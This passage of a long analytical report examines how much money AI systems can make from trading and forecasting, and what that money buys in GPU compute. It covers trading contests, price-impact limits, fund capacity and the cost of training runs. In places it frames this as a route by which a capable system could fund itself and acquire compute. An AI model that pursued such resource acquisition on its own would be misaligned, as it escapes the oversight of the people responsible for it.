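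The design of the agent affected returns far more than the choice of model. One design lost 29.15 percent on Tesla with each of the five models, so the software around the model must have determined the trades. Similarly, in the two-fleet study, the users' settings largely determined how much the agents borrowed. Trading results are therefore a poor guide to how good a model is.

### The forecasters' record

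Specialised forecasting systems have a better record, at least for accuracy. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with the forecasting start-up Preseen, explains that parity means the two groups' results are statistically indistinguishable. Either group could still be slightly more accurate than the other.

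On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, Hindustan Times reports. Other AIs took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15 percent chance of winning that summer's cup. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. If one person can build a leading forecaster with so little time and money, many others can too, which would make it harder for anyone to keep the profits from one.

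Some of these developers have also bet real money. FutureSearch, the start-up whose system finished fifth, put $100,000 into Kalshi, an American prediction market, and was 6 percent ahead after about three months. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* names him as Theo Summer, one of Preseen's founders. His money grew about 55,000-fold, equivalent to doubling about every two weeks.

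In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, a man whose AI made a profit on Kalshi says he could not repeat it, because the AI had already taken the limited easy money there. The post also relays FutureSearch's claim that it was beating the stock market by 25 percent with a market-neutral portfolio, one whose gains do not depend on the whole market rising. This is the company's own account of a short record, but if the gains lasted, they would matter much more than the Kalshi profit because the stock market is vastly larger.

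### Why an accurate forecast can lose money

Forecasting systems compete with people in tournaments, but to profit in a market they have to find prices that are wrong by more than the cost of trading. Suppose a contract pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, the true chance of rain is 90 percent, and the contract costs 90 cents. A forecaster who says 90 percent is right but can't expect to profit, because the contract is worth what it costs. If trading costs raise the price to 92 cents, the forecaster loses an average of 2 cents per contract.

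*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) gave six frontier models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from January to March 2026. All six lost between 16.0 and 30.8 percent of their money. Grok 4.20 made a profit on 52 percent of the positions it held until the event was decided, the highest rate of the six, but it lost 20 percent of its money. Success rates like this are hard to interpret without the prices, because a trader who pays 70 cents each for $1 contracts that pay out 52 percent of the time loses 18 cents per contract on average. The models also sold most of their positions early, usually at a loss.

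Between 71 and 97 percent of each model's settled positions were in weather markets. These are a poor place to look for an edge because anyone can read the official forecasts, so prices probably reflect them already. The models that did more research did no better. Searching adds to the cost of a forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast more profitable if it finds only what other traders already know.

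The same six models lost only 1.1 percent on average on Polymarket, where they could trade in any market on the exchange. The small loss may reflect better choices or easier markets, but one model made no trades there and another made only 18. In these contests, a model can rank near the top simply by not trading, because it keeps its money.

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, work out how accuracy and profit are connected. For a contract with two outcomes, let *q* be the price, *p* the forecaster's probability and *r* the true chance. The forecaster buys *p* − *q* contracts, or bets the other way if this is negative, so that bets are larger where the disagreement is larger. Before costs, the expected profit is

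(*p* − *q*)(*r* − *q*) = ½[(*r* − *q*)² − (*r* − *p*)²] + ½(*p* − *q*)².

The part in square brackets measures how much more accurate the forecaster is than the price. The last part depends only on how far the forecast is from the price. If the forecast equals the price, the profit is zero, however accurate they are. Trading costs reduce the total. These include price impact, which is how much a trader's own order moves the price against them.

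A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still make money. Suppose a contract's price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60 percent and the forecaster says 90 percent. The forecast is three times as far from the truth as the price is, but it correctly implies that the contract is underpriced, so each contract the forecaster buys earns 10 cents on average.

When an event has three or more outcomes, a forecaster can be more accurate than the market and still lose money. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the first of three outcomes is priced at 10 cents and has a true chance of 5 percent, but the forecaster gives it a 61 percent chance. The forecasts for all three outcomes are more accurate overall than the prices. However, a forecaster who bets only on the outcome with the largest disagreement buys this one and loses half the stake on average. The Kelly criterion, a formula for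 choosing the size of a bet, can fail in a similar way because it assumes the forecaster's probabilities are correct.

Gu and colleagues simulated different ways of betting on 94,453 forecasts by 18 frontier models, using archived prices from Kalshi and Polymarket. When bets were proportional to the gap between a model's forecast and the market price, one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 39 percent on the money staked, Claude Fable 5 earned 29 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 27 percent. All three were also more accurate than the market prices. A version of GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the prices but still earned 17 percent. Most of the models lost money, and the simulation assumed that the bets would not move prices.

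In a live trial, Gu and colleagues gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to bet on Kalshi. After 26 days it had $360.67, a gain of 80 percent after fees. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain falls to 24 percent. They present the trial as a check that the method can stay profitable after real trading costs, not as proof of a lasting edge. It is a fair test of that at this scale, where the bets are too small to move prices much.

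### How long it takes to rule out luck

The usual measure of a trading record is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns. A fund that beats the safe return by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, has a Sharpe ratio of 1. That is a good record, but a single year of it is weak evidence of skill, because a fund that only matched the safe return on average would still beat it by 10 points or more in about one year out of six.

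Longer records are more informative because good and bad luck partly cancel out. If yearly returns are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, their average over *T* years has a standard error of σ/√*T*. Dividing the average return by this error gives the t-statistic, which equals the Sharpe ratio times √*T*. Researchers commonly ask for a t-statistic of at least 2, which a trader with no skill would reach about one time in 44. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 therefore needs four years to reach it, compared with one year for a ratio of 2 and 16 years for a ratio of 0.5.

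None of the public trials is nearly long enough to distinguish an ordinary edge from luck. In a two-week contest like Alpha Arena's, a model would need a Sharpe ratio above 10 to reach a t-statistic of 2. FutureSearch gained 6 percent in about three months, a rate of about 24 percent a year. If its portfolio's standard deviation is also 24 percent a year, its Sharpe ratio is about 1 and its t-statistic is about 0.5.

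The live trial by Gu and colleagues had a Sharpe ratio of 3.35, which is outstanding if it lasts. But the trial covered 26 days, for which the formula gives a t-statistic of only 0.9. The researchers report a 90 percent interval of 0.90 to 6.12, which excludes zero but is much narrower than the formula implies.

A high t-statistic can also reflect a rising market. The best Tesla agent in *When Agents Trade* had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 over two months, for a t-statistic of about 2.6. Simply holding Tesla stock gave a ratio of 6.00 and a t-statistic of about 2.4. Both results are high mainly because Tesla did very well in those two months. A test for skill has to use the agent's return minus the return on a comparable investment.

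Prediction markets can give an answer sooner, because a trader can make many bets that settle within days. Someone who wins 55 percent of even-money bets needs about 400 of them to reach a t-statistic of 2, and an AI could place that many in a week or two. But this figure assumes the bets are independent. In Prediction Arena, Grok 4.20 was 15.5 percent ahead on 6 February, after more than two weeks of correct predictions. Five days later, several related positions lost money at the same time, and it lost 9 percent in about five hours. If the trial had ended on 6 February, Grok 4.20 would have looked like a profitable trader.

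Barton and colleagues measured the effect of luck by running agents with identical instructions, and the results differed by about $3,500. In another test, they moved an agent's schedule by 15 minutes, which turned a loss of $88 into a gain of $21. They advise treating each day as one observation, however many trades it contains, because trades on the same day depend on the same market movements. Counting every trade separately made their margins of error about two and a half times too narrow.

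### Picking winners afterwards

The t-statistic is valid only if the trader was chosen before the results were known. Among 100 traders with no skill, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one will reach a t-statistic of 2, and that is the one people will hear about. Similarly, if eight models each have a one-in-five chance of making money, at least one will do so in about five contests out of six. Flat Circle's count of a winner in every arena is therefore roughly what one would expect even if no model had any skill. The median is much more informative because nobody can choose it after the fact.

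Social media adds another round of selection. The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes a post with 4.7 million views about a claimed 5,860 percent return in two days on Polymarket. Another account later debunked the claim. The article also describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer whose AI agent made about 7 percent in 30 days on a simulated account, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 4.5 percent. The agent's account was down 22 percent at its lowest point. Nesler says anyone could make money that way with dumb luck.

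The $1.94 million from Preseen's developer is harder to dismiss. With fair bets, the chance of multiplying a stake by some number is at most one divided by that number, so the chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million is at most about one in 55,000. If a million people each started with $35 and kept staking everything on fair bets until they reached that sum or lost it all, about 18 would succeed. Kalshi and Polymarket have millions of users, so luck alone could produce one such fortune.

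But very few users bet like that, and more than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the American midterm elections in November 2026, according to an analysis reported in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. Preseen's system also came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, although it missed the top five in the summer. Skill probably explains at least part of the gain. The individual bets would be a better test of this than the total, because luck can easily produce a fortune from a few long shots but hardly ever from thousands of small, unrelated bets.

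Public results may also understate how well the best AI trading systems perform. An edge usually shrinks when others copy it, so traders who have one have a reason to keep it secret. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that no AI trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting edge. He added that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while". Public results are still good evidence that giving an ordinary frontier model a trading account and simple instructions does not reliably make money, because many people have tried that publicly.

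### Backtests and leaked prices

Since live records take so long to build up, traders usually backtest a strategy first, which means testing it on past prices. A quantitative fund can fit a statistical model to prices up to 2015 and see how it would have done in 2016. This doesn't work for a language model whose training data run into 2026. If the model is tested on March 2020, its training data already include the market crash caused by the pandemic. It may use this information even if it is told to ignore it, so its profits could come from memory rather than skill, a problem called lookahead bias.

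One remedy is to test only on events after the model's training data end, as StockBench did. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared older and newer Polymarket questions and found that four Claude models did no better on the older ones, some of whose answers they could have seen in training. So leaked answers do not always raise scores, at least when the questions are obscure or a model can't recall the outcome. But famous share prices are among the easiest things for a model to recall. The models in this study had no web access, and on the newer questions they were only slightly more accurate than a forecaster who always gave the same probability, equal to the overall share of questions that ended in "yes".

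Forecasting start-ups use a related method. They give their systems a snapshot of the information available before a past event, check the predictions, then adjust the instructions and run the system again. The snapshot limits what the system can look up, but not what the underlying model learned in training. Repeated testing on the same questions also reintroduces selection bias, because a developer who tries enough versions will find one that suits those questions by chance. Barton and colleagues tested 35 overlapping definitions of a trading signal, and only one gave a result clearly above zero, which is about what chance would produce.

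A live trial avoids both problems, but a model with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years to build a convincing record, and its developer will probably have replaced it long before then.

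## How much money can be taken out of markets

Even a trader with a lasting edge cannot keep growing his money at the same rate. If Preseen's developer kept up his pace on Kalshi for another forty weeks, his $1.94 million would become about $2 trillion. He will run out of mispriced contracts long before then. Moving to bigger markets would only delay this, because competitors have already corrected most of the wrong prices there, and a trader who finds one they missed pushes it toward the correct price as he buys.

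### Why some profit is left

According to the efficient-market hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama reviewed in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), prices fully reflect the available information. If a share is worth $50 given what people know and sells for $48, traders buy it until it costs $50. In the weak version of the hypothesis, the available information includes only past prices. The semi-strong version covers all public information, and the strong version adds private information. If the semi-strong version were exactly true, a language model would gain no trading advantage from reading the news.

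Market prices can't fully reflect all available information if that information costs money to gather. Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices already reflected everything, nobody who paid for research would earn the money back, so people would stop doing it. Prices would then reflect no research, and anyone who did some could profit.

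In their model, traders can learn part of an asset's return by paying a fixed cost, and the rest is unknowable. Some traders pay, while others look only at the price. Informed buying pushes the price up, so a high price can signal good news to the others. But the supply of the asset also varies at random, so they can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or a shortage. This noise protects the informed traders' profit. As more traders pay, each of them gains less, because the price reveals more of what they know and fewer uninformed traders remain to trade with. The number of informed traders settles where paying is no better than not paying.

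Every trader in the model faces the same research cost, so nobody comes out ahead after paying it. An AI that could do the same research for a hundredth of the cost would come out ahead, which is a good theoretical reason to expect some profit from AI trading. But Grossman and Stiglitz also show that cheaper information makes prices more informative. Once many traders have cheap AI research, less mispricing is left for any of them to exploit.

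### The limit set by price impact

Suppose a trader does find a wrong price. Let *e* be the edge, *s* the standard deviation of the asset's daily price changes, *V* the value traded in it each day and *Q* the size of the order, in dollars. Price impact costs roughly *k*·*s*·√(*Q*/*V*) per dollar, where *k* is a constant near 1, so an order four times as large costs twice as much per dollar. The expected profit is

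*eQ* − *ksQ*√(*Q*/*V*).

Adding a dollar to the order gains *e* but adds (3/2)·*ks*√(*Q*/*V*) to the cost, because the extra dollar also makes the rest of the order more expensive. Profit peaks where these are equal, at

*Q*\* = *V*(2*e*/3*ks*)².

At this size, price impact takes two-thirds of the edge, leaving a profit of *Q*\*·*e*/3. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) finds the same fraction with a more detailed model in which impact fades over time.

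Suppose a trader has an edge of 0.1 percent in a share that moves 2 percent a day and trades $1 billion a day, with *k* = 1. The best order is about $1.1 million, with an expected profit of about $370. An order of $2.5 million earns nothing because its price impact cancels the whole edge, and an order of $10 million based on the same forecast loses $10,000.

The maximum profit grows with the cube of the edge, so doubling the edge multiplies the profit by eight. The table shows this for the same share. The second column shows how often the trader must be right about the direction of the next day's move, assuming that moves follow a bell curve and the trader is equally likely to be right about large and small ones.

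| Edge | Right about direction | Best order | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53% | $1.1 million | $370 |
| 0.2% | 56% | $4.4 million | $2,960 |
| 0.5% | 66% | $28 million | $46,000 |
| 1.6% | 100% | $284 million | $1.5 million |

A trader with the edge in the first row, who is right 53 percent of the time, would need to make about 76,000 such trades every trading day to earn $7 billion a year. People who expect little from AI trading can cite that figure, but those who expect a lot can cite the next row, where being right 56 percent of the time brings in eight times as much.

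The last row gives a rough ceiling for this kind of trading. Someone who always knew which way each of 500 such shares would move the next day would make about $190 billion a year. This assumes that other people would keep trading normally with someone who is never wrong. The trader's orders would also be 28 percent of a day's trading, above the 0.01 to 10 percent range of the roughly 190,000 real orders that Hey and colleagues analysed. Trading other assets and forecasting further ahead would raise the ceiling.

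The square-root rule has strong support. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used almost eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records that let them follow individual trading desks. Across 2,299 datasets on liquid stocks, the exponent averaged 0.489, and they conclude that it is one half within the margin of error. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) gives a wider range of 0.4 to 0.7 from earlier work. With exponents in that range, doubling the edge would multiply the maximum profit by about 5 to 11.

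The constant is less certain. Sato and Kanazawa's average is 0.84, but this measures the whole price move from the start to the end of an order. A trader who buys steadily pays about two-thirds of that move on average, and pays again when selling, which makes *k* about 1.1 for the complete trade. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) found a lower constant for Apple shares, between 0.34 and 0.69. The lower figure would raise the $370 to about $1,800.

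These calculations are for a single trade, but funds care about a strategy's capacity, the amount of money it can use before price impact wipes out its profit. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) points out that capacity would be unlimited if every cost were a fixed percentage, like a broker's commission. It is finite because price impact costs more per dollar as orders grow. Strategies that trade less often have more capacity, so a fund that holds shares for years can use far more money than one that replaces its portfolio every few days.

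### Medallion's size

Renaissance's Medallion fund, a narrow trader with a large edge, returned an average of 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. It had no losing year in that period, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. Bradford Cornell of the University of California, Los Angeles, the professor in the title, offered Medallion as a possible counterexample to market efficiency.

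If Medallion had reinvested everything at that rate, its original $20 million would have become $374 trillion by the end of 2020, about seven times the value of the American stock market. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, make this calculation to show why people shouldn't compound the yearly figures. The fund's trading profit over the 31 years was a little over $100 billion. Its managers kept the fund at about $5.2 billion for most of 2002 to 2009 and near $10 billion from 2010 to 2018, so most of the profit had to leave the fund instead of compounding in it. Between 2010 and 2018, the fund made about $7.1 billion a year on average.

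Guo and Liu suggest that $10 billion may be the most that Medallion can use. The fund could be at its limit while still earning more than 70 percent a year because, as derived above, the average dollar keeps a third of its edge at the most profitable size, while an additional dollar earns nothing. The managers, who had every reason to want a bigger fund, evidently thought that additional dollars would earn too little. The figures stop in 2018, and markets have grown since, so the limit today may be higher.

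Renaissance also runs funds for outside investors, but their returns have been far lower than Medallion's. Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* reports that Cornell called their record "relatively mundane". In the first seven months of 2026, one gained 4.5 percent and another 14 percent, according to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026). If Renaissance could use Medallion's methods to earn similar returns on much larger sums, it would have little reason to offer its clients so much less.

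### Why skill shows up in a fund's size

A fund that takes outside money usually grows past its most profitable size. In Berk and Green's model (*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, 2004), investors move money to managers who have done well, and managers find it harder to beat the market as their funds grow. Investors keep adding money to a skilled manager's fund until it is so large that they can expect no more from it, after fees, than from an index fund.

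For example, suppose a manager beats the market by 5 percentage points on the first few dollars, loses one point for every $1 billion in the fund, and charges a 1 percent fee. Investors keep adding money until the fund reaches $4 billion. It then beats the market by 1 point, or $40 million a year, all of which goes to the manager in fees. A manager investing only their own money would stop at $2.5 billion and make $62.5 million a year more than the market return. Medallion, which mostly manages its employees' money, is more like the second case.

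Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green's model handles departures from a fund's best size incorrectly, and proposes an alternative. But if the model is roughly right, an AI-run fund with $50 billion and average returns might still be very good at forecasting. Its results would also be weak evidence of what the same system could earn with $500 million of its owner's money.

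### The profits of all hedge funds

Hedge funds made a record $543 billion for their investors in 2025, according to LCH Investments estimates published by Hedge Fund Alpha, which put the 2024 figure at $289 billion. The British firm TCI made $18.9 billion in 2025, the most any hedge fund firm has made in a year, according to *This U.K. firm chalked up the biggest hedge-fund profit ever last year* (Rimmer, 2026). Citadel held the previous record, $16 billion.

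Better forecasting alone would not be enough to earn the $543 billion. The funds earned it on about $5 trillion of capital, a level the industry first passed at the end of 2025, according to HFR's *Global Hedge Fund Industry Capital Surges Past Historic $5 Trillion Milestone* (2026). Much of the gain came from owning assets whose prices rose, which requires capital more than skill. In the first half of 2026, hedge funds returned 7.0 percent and the 100 largest returned 6.0 percent, according to Hedgeweek's *Largest hedge funds lag behind wider industry in H1 2026* (2026). The S&P 500 rose 9.6 percent in the same period. This comparison suggests that the profit from skill alone is much smaller than the total, though it doesn't show that hedge funds lack skill, because many take less risk than the index.

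On the other hand, banks and firms that trade only their own capital also make money from markets, and possibly neither they nor hedge funds are close to the maximum. Past profits depended on the forecasts people had. If AI forecasts are much better, the cube in the derivation makes those profits a poor guide to what AI could make.

### Large errors in small markets

Prices seem to be easiest to beat where little money is at stake. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared Kalshi's prices before the 2024 American elections with three poll-based forecasting models. They considered a trader who bought one contract a day in each contest, on whichever side was priced below one model's forecast. In the national presidential race, this trader would have lost between 92 and 100 cents per dollar, depending on the model. In the Senate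 races, the result would have ranged from a loss of 7 cents to a gain of 5. But in 24 House districts, a trader who followed FiveThirtyEight's model would have gained 58 cents per dollar.

Kalshi's users bought $168 million of the two main national contracts, but only $236,000 of the contracts on all 24 House districts combined. If the trader had made all those House purchases and earned 58 cents per dollar, the profit would have been about $137,000. In practice it would have been much less, because orders of that size would have moved the prices.

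The study covers one election, and its presidential results depend on a single outcome, so any model that gave Donald Trump a lower chance than the market did was bound to look less accurate when he won. The House contracts had been trading for only six days, and Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that they can't tell whether a thin market or a bad week explains those results. Still, the pattern is consistent with traders putting more effort into correcting prices where there is more to gain. PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, was also less accurate on the national race than the markets without a limit. The cap may have let wrong prices persist, but it also kept anyone from making much money from them.

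### How predictable events are

An AI's maximum edge depends partly on how predictable the future is. Daniel Reeves thinks the best human forecasters may already be near the limit. He bases this on a 2010 study he co-wrote, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent on sports results and 6 percent on films' box-office takings. If a market's combined knowledge adds so little to a simple model, most of the remaining error may be chance, in which case AI would level off at human level or slightly above it.

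Scott Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, though he sees only about a 70 percent chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. He notes that the percentages measure reductions in average error, and a useful improvement can look small on that measure. In the sports data, switching from the formula to the market helped half as much as learning which teams were playing and how good they were. Sport is also unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep it that way, using salary caps and a draft that shares out new players. On Metaculus, where most questions are about world events, professional forecasters beat blind guessing by about three times as much as the markets did in sport.

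Alexander then estimates how good forecasting might get, on a scale where an average person scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Professional forecasters score about 35, the best AI systems about 30 and the best human team between 40 and 50. If AI improves on the best humans by as much as prediction markets improved on the crude formulas, it will reach 56. If it improves on them by as much as the best team improved on ordinary professionals, it will reach 65. Some of these numbers come from rough calculations and guesses, so they mainly show that AI could improve a lot without an extraordinary breakthrough.

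Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has real limits, since looking further ahead often takes exponentially more measurements. But he points out that humans aren't necessarily close to those limits. According to a list he cites, experience produces real expertise in some professions, such as weather forecasting, but not in others, such as stockbroking. He attributes the difference largely to the quality of feedback. This could mean that AI has a lot of room to improve on stockbrokers, or equally that there is very little for any learner to learn from prices.

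For trading, Reeves's sports data may be more relevant than Alexander's world events, because traders remove predictable patterns from prices, much as sports leagues try to keep games unpredictable. An AI could become far better than people at forecasting wars and elections and still be only slightly better than the market at forecasting share prices. But profit grows with the cube of the edge, so a slight improvement could still make a great deal of money, even if Reeves is right about the ceiling.

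### When rivals run similar models

The calculations so far assume that only one trader has the forecast. If several firms build their systems on the same frontier model and feed it the same news, they will often want to buy the same shares at the same time, and each will pay a price moved by all their orders. If *n* traders share an edge *e* and each chooses the order that is best for itself, each keeps *e*/(2*n* + 1) per dollar traded. A single trader keeps a third of the edge, as before, while each of ten traders keeps a twenty-first. In the earlier example, the single trader made $370, whereas ten rivals would make about $108 between them, or $11 each.

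A trading edge can also disappear even when no one's orders are large enough to erase it. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) studies the collapse of profits from short-term trend-following (buying what has just risen and selling what has just fallen). It roughly calculates that trend-following funds moved prices too little to explain the collapse. A derivation that treats the edge as fixed therefore overestimates how long the profits will last.

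Positions that many traders share are also dangerous to exit. In late June 2026, funds that trade by computer model had their worst five days since December 2023. According to NPinvestor's *Citadel leverede tocifrede afkast i første halvår trods quant-uro i juni* (2026), Goldman Sachs blamed this mainly on traders abandoning positions that too many of them held.

Borrowed money makes forced selling much worse. Situational Awareness, a fund run by the AI commentator Leopold Aschenbrenner, had grown to $45 billion by betting heavily on technology companies, and had reportedly borrowed up to four times its own capital. In July 2026 it lost 67 percent as chip shares fell, and it had to sell most of its listed shares to repay its banks, including some to Citadel at a discount. The fund was run by humans, and its slow strategy helps explain how it could grow so far beyond Medallion's size. An AI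 that borrowed as heavily to grow faster would face the same risk.

But competition doesn't destroy every edge. Medallion kept its returns for three decades while many talented people tried to copy it. It guarded its methods closely, which would be harder for a firm whose forecasts come from a model that anyone can rent.

### Finding new information or founding a company

A very capable system might avoid this competition by discovering things nobody else knows. Suppose it pieces together from scattered data that a company's new drug works, and that its shares will rise from $10 to $20 when the results come out. This edge is far larger than any in the table, but the company's size limits the total gain. If the company is worth $1 billion at $10 a share, all the buyers together can gain at most $1 billion, and only if every owner sells at that price. The system's own purchases would push the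 price towards $20, so the sellers would get part of the gain. Some of the data might also be confidential, in which case trading on it could be illegal.

Each discovery pays only once, so the income depends on how many the system can make. AI has an advantage over a human fund here because its owner can run more copies and have each one study different companies. Total income could grow roughly in line with the number of copies until they run out of mispriced companies large enough to matter, and nobody knows how many of these there are.

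Other people think that a system this capable would do little trading, because it could make more by founding a company. Traders beat the market by profiting from other traders' mistakes, which are limited, whereas a company can create something new and keep part of its value. Apple alone made more than $90 billion in profit in each financial year from 2021 to 2025, almost five times the largest yearly gain by any hedge fund. The record $543 billion that all hedge funds made is about half of 1 percent of yearly world output, which is over $100 trillion. Tegmark's Omegas reached the same conclusion when they chose films over shares, and AI developers earn revenue mainly by selling the use of their models, not by trading with them.

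Trading is still the easier way to start. It needs no product, staff or customers, and a good forecaster can make its first profit within days, while Apple took decades to reach its present size. It might make sense to trade until the strategy reaches its capacity and then put the profits into a business. The system could also combine the two by buying a company's shares and then improving how it is run. But if the system can only place orders, its owner would have to hire people to run the company, and they would face competition from every other well-funded company.

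## What money buys in computing hardware

A trader who has taken money out of the market can spend it on compute. Most AI compute comes from GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations at once, and most AI developers want Nvidia's. Its H100, released in 2022, is the usual standard for comparing prices. The H200 is a version with more memory, and the B200 and B300 belong to the faster Blackwell generation.

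A buyer can lawfully rent these chips by the hour, reserve them for a fixed period, buy them outright, or build a data centre to house them. Bigger commitments usually lower the hourly cost, but they tie up more money and take longer to arrange.

### Renting, reserving, buying and building

On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop at any time. In late 2026, Nebius, a company that specialises in AI computing, lists an H100 at $4.50 an hour in its *AI Cloud pricing*. It also rents out H100s from $0.79 an hour on condition that it can interrupt the customer's work, and that price can change every 15 minutes.

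Amazon's cloud division, AWS, guarantees access to chips for short periods, usually a day to several weeks, as ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* explains. The customer pays the reservation fee when booking. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, the customer can't cancel the reservation, which can start between 30 minutes and eight weeks after booking. The table compares Nebius's on-demand prices with the US reservation prices in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, which took effect in July 2026.

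| Chip | On demand, per hour | Short reservation, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $4.50 | $5.19 |
| H200 | $5.40 | $5.97 |
| B200 | $8.50 | $12.36 |
| B300 | $9.50 | $14.04 |

Many customers pay much less than this. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the price of completed H100 rentals at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, when the median advertised price was $3.53. The two figures come from different samples, so the gap only approximates the discount. But large customers negotiate, and the lower figure gives more weight to their rentals. At the high end, CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* listed a server with eight H100s at $49.24 an hour in December 2025, or $6.16 per chip.

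Most spending in the rental market goes to longer contracts. In April 2026, a one-year contract for H100s cost between $2.10 and $2.70 per chip per hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, and providers typically wanted 25 percent upfront. At $2.40, a customer renting 64 chips for a year would pay about $1.35 million, about $340,000 of it upfront. The largest AI developers sign for four or five years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes deals for 50 or 100 megawatts of capacity, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of the newest chips. In spring 2026, customers had already booked all capacity due to come online before August or September, so a newcomer might have had to wait five months or more.

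Buying a chip makes sense for someone who will use it constantly. The New Indian Express reports that Nvidia sells its RTX PRO 6000, a less powerful chip for workstations, for $16,000, up from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025. Nebius rents out the same model for $1.80 an hour, so the purchase price equals about a year of rent. The owner must also pay for electricity, maintenance and eventually a replacement. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, from Tom's Hardware, gives an international price of about $600,000 per Blackwell B300 "rack". The price suggests a server with eight chips, at $75,000 each. If so, renting the same chips on demand from Nebius would cost more than the purchase price after about eleven months. Delivery times depend on the buyer, because big technology companies secure their supplies through long-term agreements and smaller firms have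 less bargaining power.

At $75,000 per chip, the servers for a 100-megawatt data centre would cost $3.6 billion, excluding the building, cooling and power connection. Elon Musk said in October 2026 that SpaceX had borrowed $40 billion to buy GPUs and expand its data centres, according to Asianet Newsable. If SpaceX spent the whole loan on servers at that price, it would get about 530,000 chips. In April, the head of the cloud company Vultr told Wall Street Journal reporters that data centres took a long time to build and that others had already claimed all the power available through 2026. Their article appeared in Hindustan Times as *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*.

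### Three budgets

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the numerical precision commonly used for training. In practice a training run might achieve 40 percent of that, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. The number of operations a budget buys is therefore

(budget ÷ hourly price) × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4,

or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations for each hour of rent. The next table uses a price of $3, which lies between the completed and advertised prices of October 2026. The last column compares each budget with a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a round number near the scale of recent frontier models.

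| Budget | H100-hours | H100s for a year | Operations | Runs of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.94 million | 650,000 | 74 | 9.2 × 10²³ | 0.009 |
| $100 million | 33 million | 3,800 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.47 |
| $10 billion | 3.3 billion | 380,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 47 |

The smallest budget, which is what Preseen's developer made on Kalshi, would pay for just under 1 percent of such a run. That might be enough to give an existing model some further training but not to build a competitive one. A full run would take about 70 million H100-hours and cost about $210 million. At the list prices above, it would cost roughly $320 million from Nebius or $365 million from AWS. All these figures cover only rent, not the experiments that precede a big run, failed attempts, data or staff.

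The H100 is a reasonable choice for this calculation, even though it is an old chip. SemiAnalysis notes that it is still the best value for some training work, which is one reason demand has held up.

These prices are a reasonable guide for somebody who wants 74 chips, at least when there is no shortage, but a much poorer one for somebody spending $100 million. AWS lets one organisation reserve at most 256 servers for any given date, or 2,048 H100s, which is fewer than the 3,800 that $100 million would pay for. The limit matters more if the buyer is in a hurry, because finishing a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s at once, nearly 16 times what AWS allows. Nebius asks anyone who wants a large cluster to contact its sales staff, and the price then depends on negotiation. It could fall below the list price, since Nebius offers discounts to customers who reserve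 large clusters for months, or rise above it if other buyers want the same chips.

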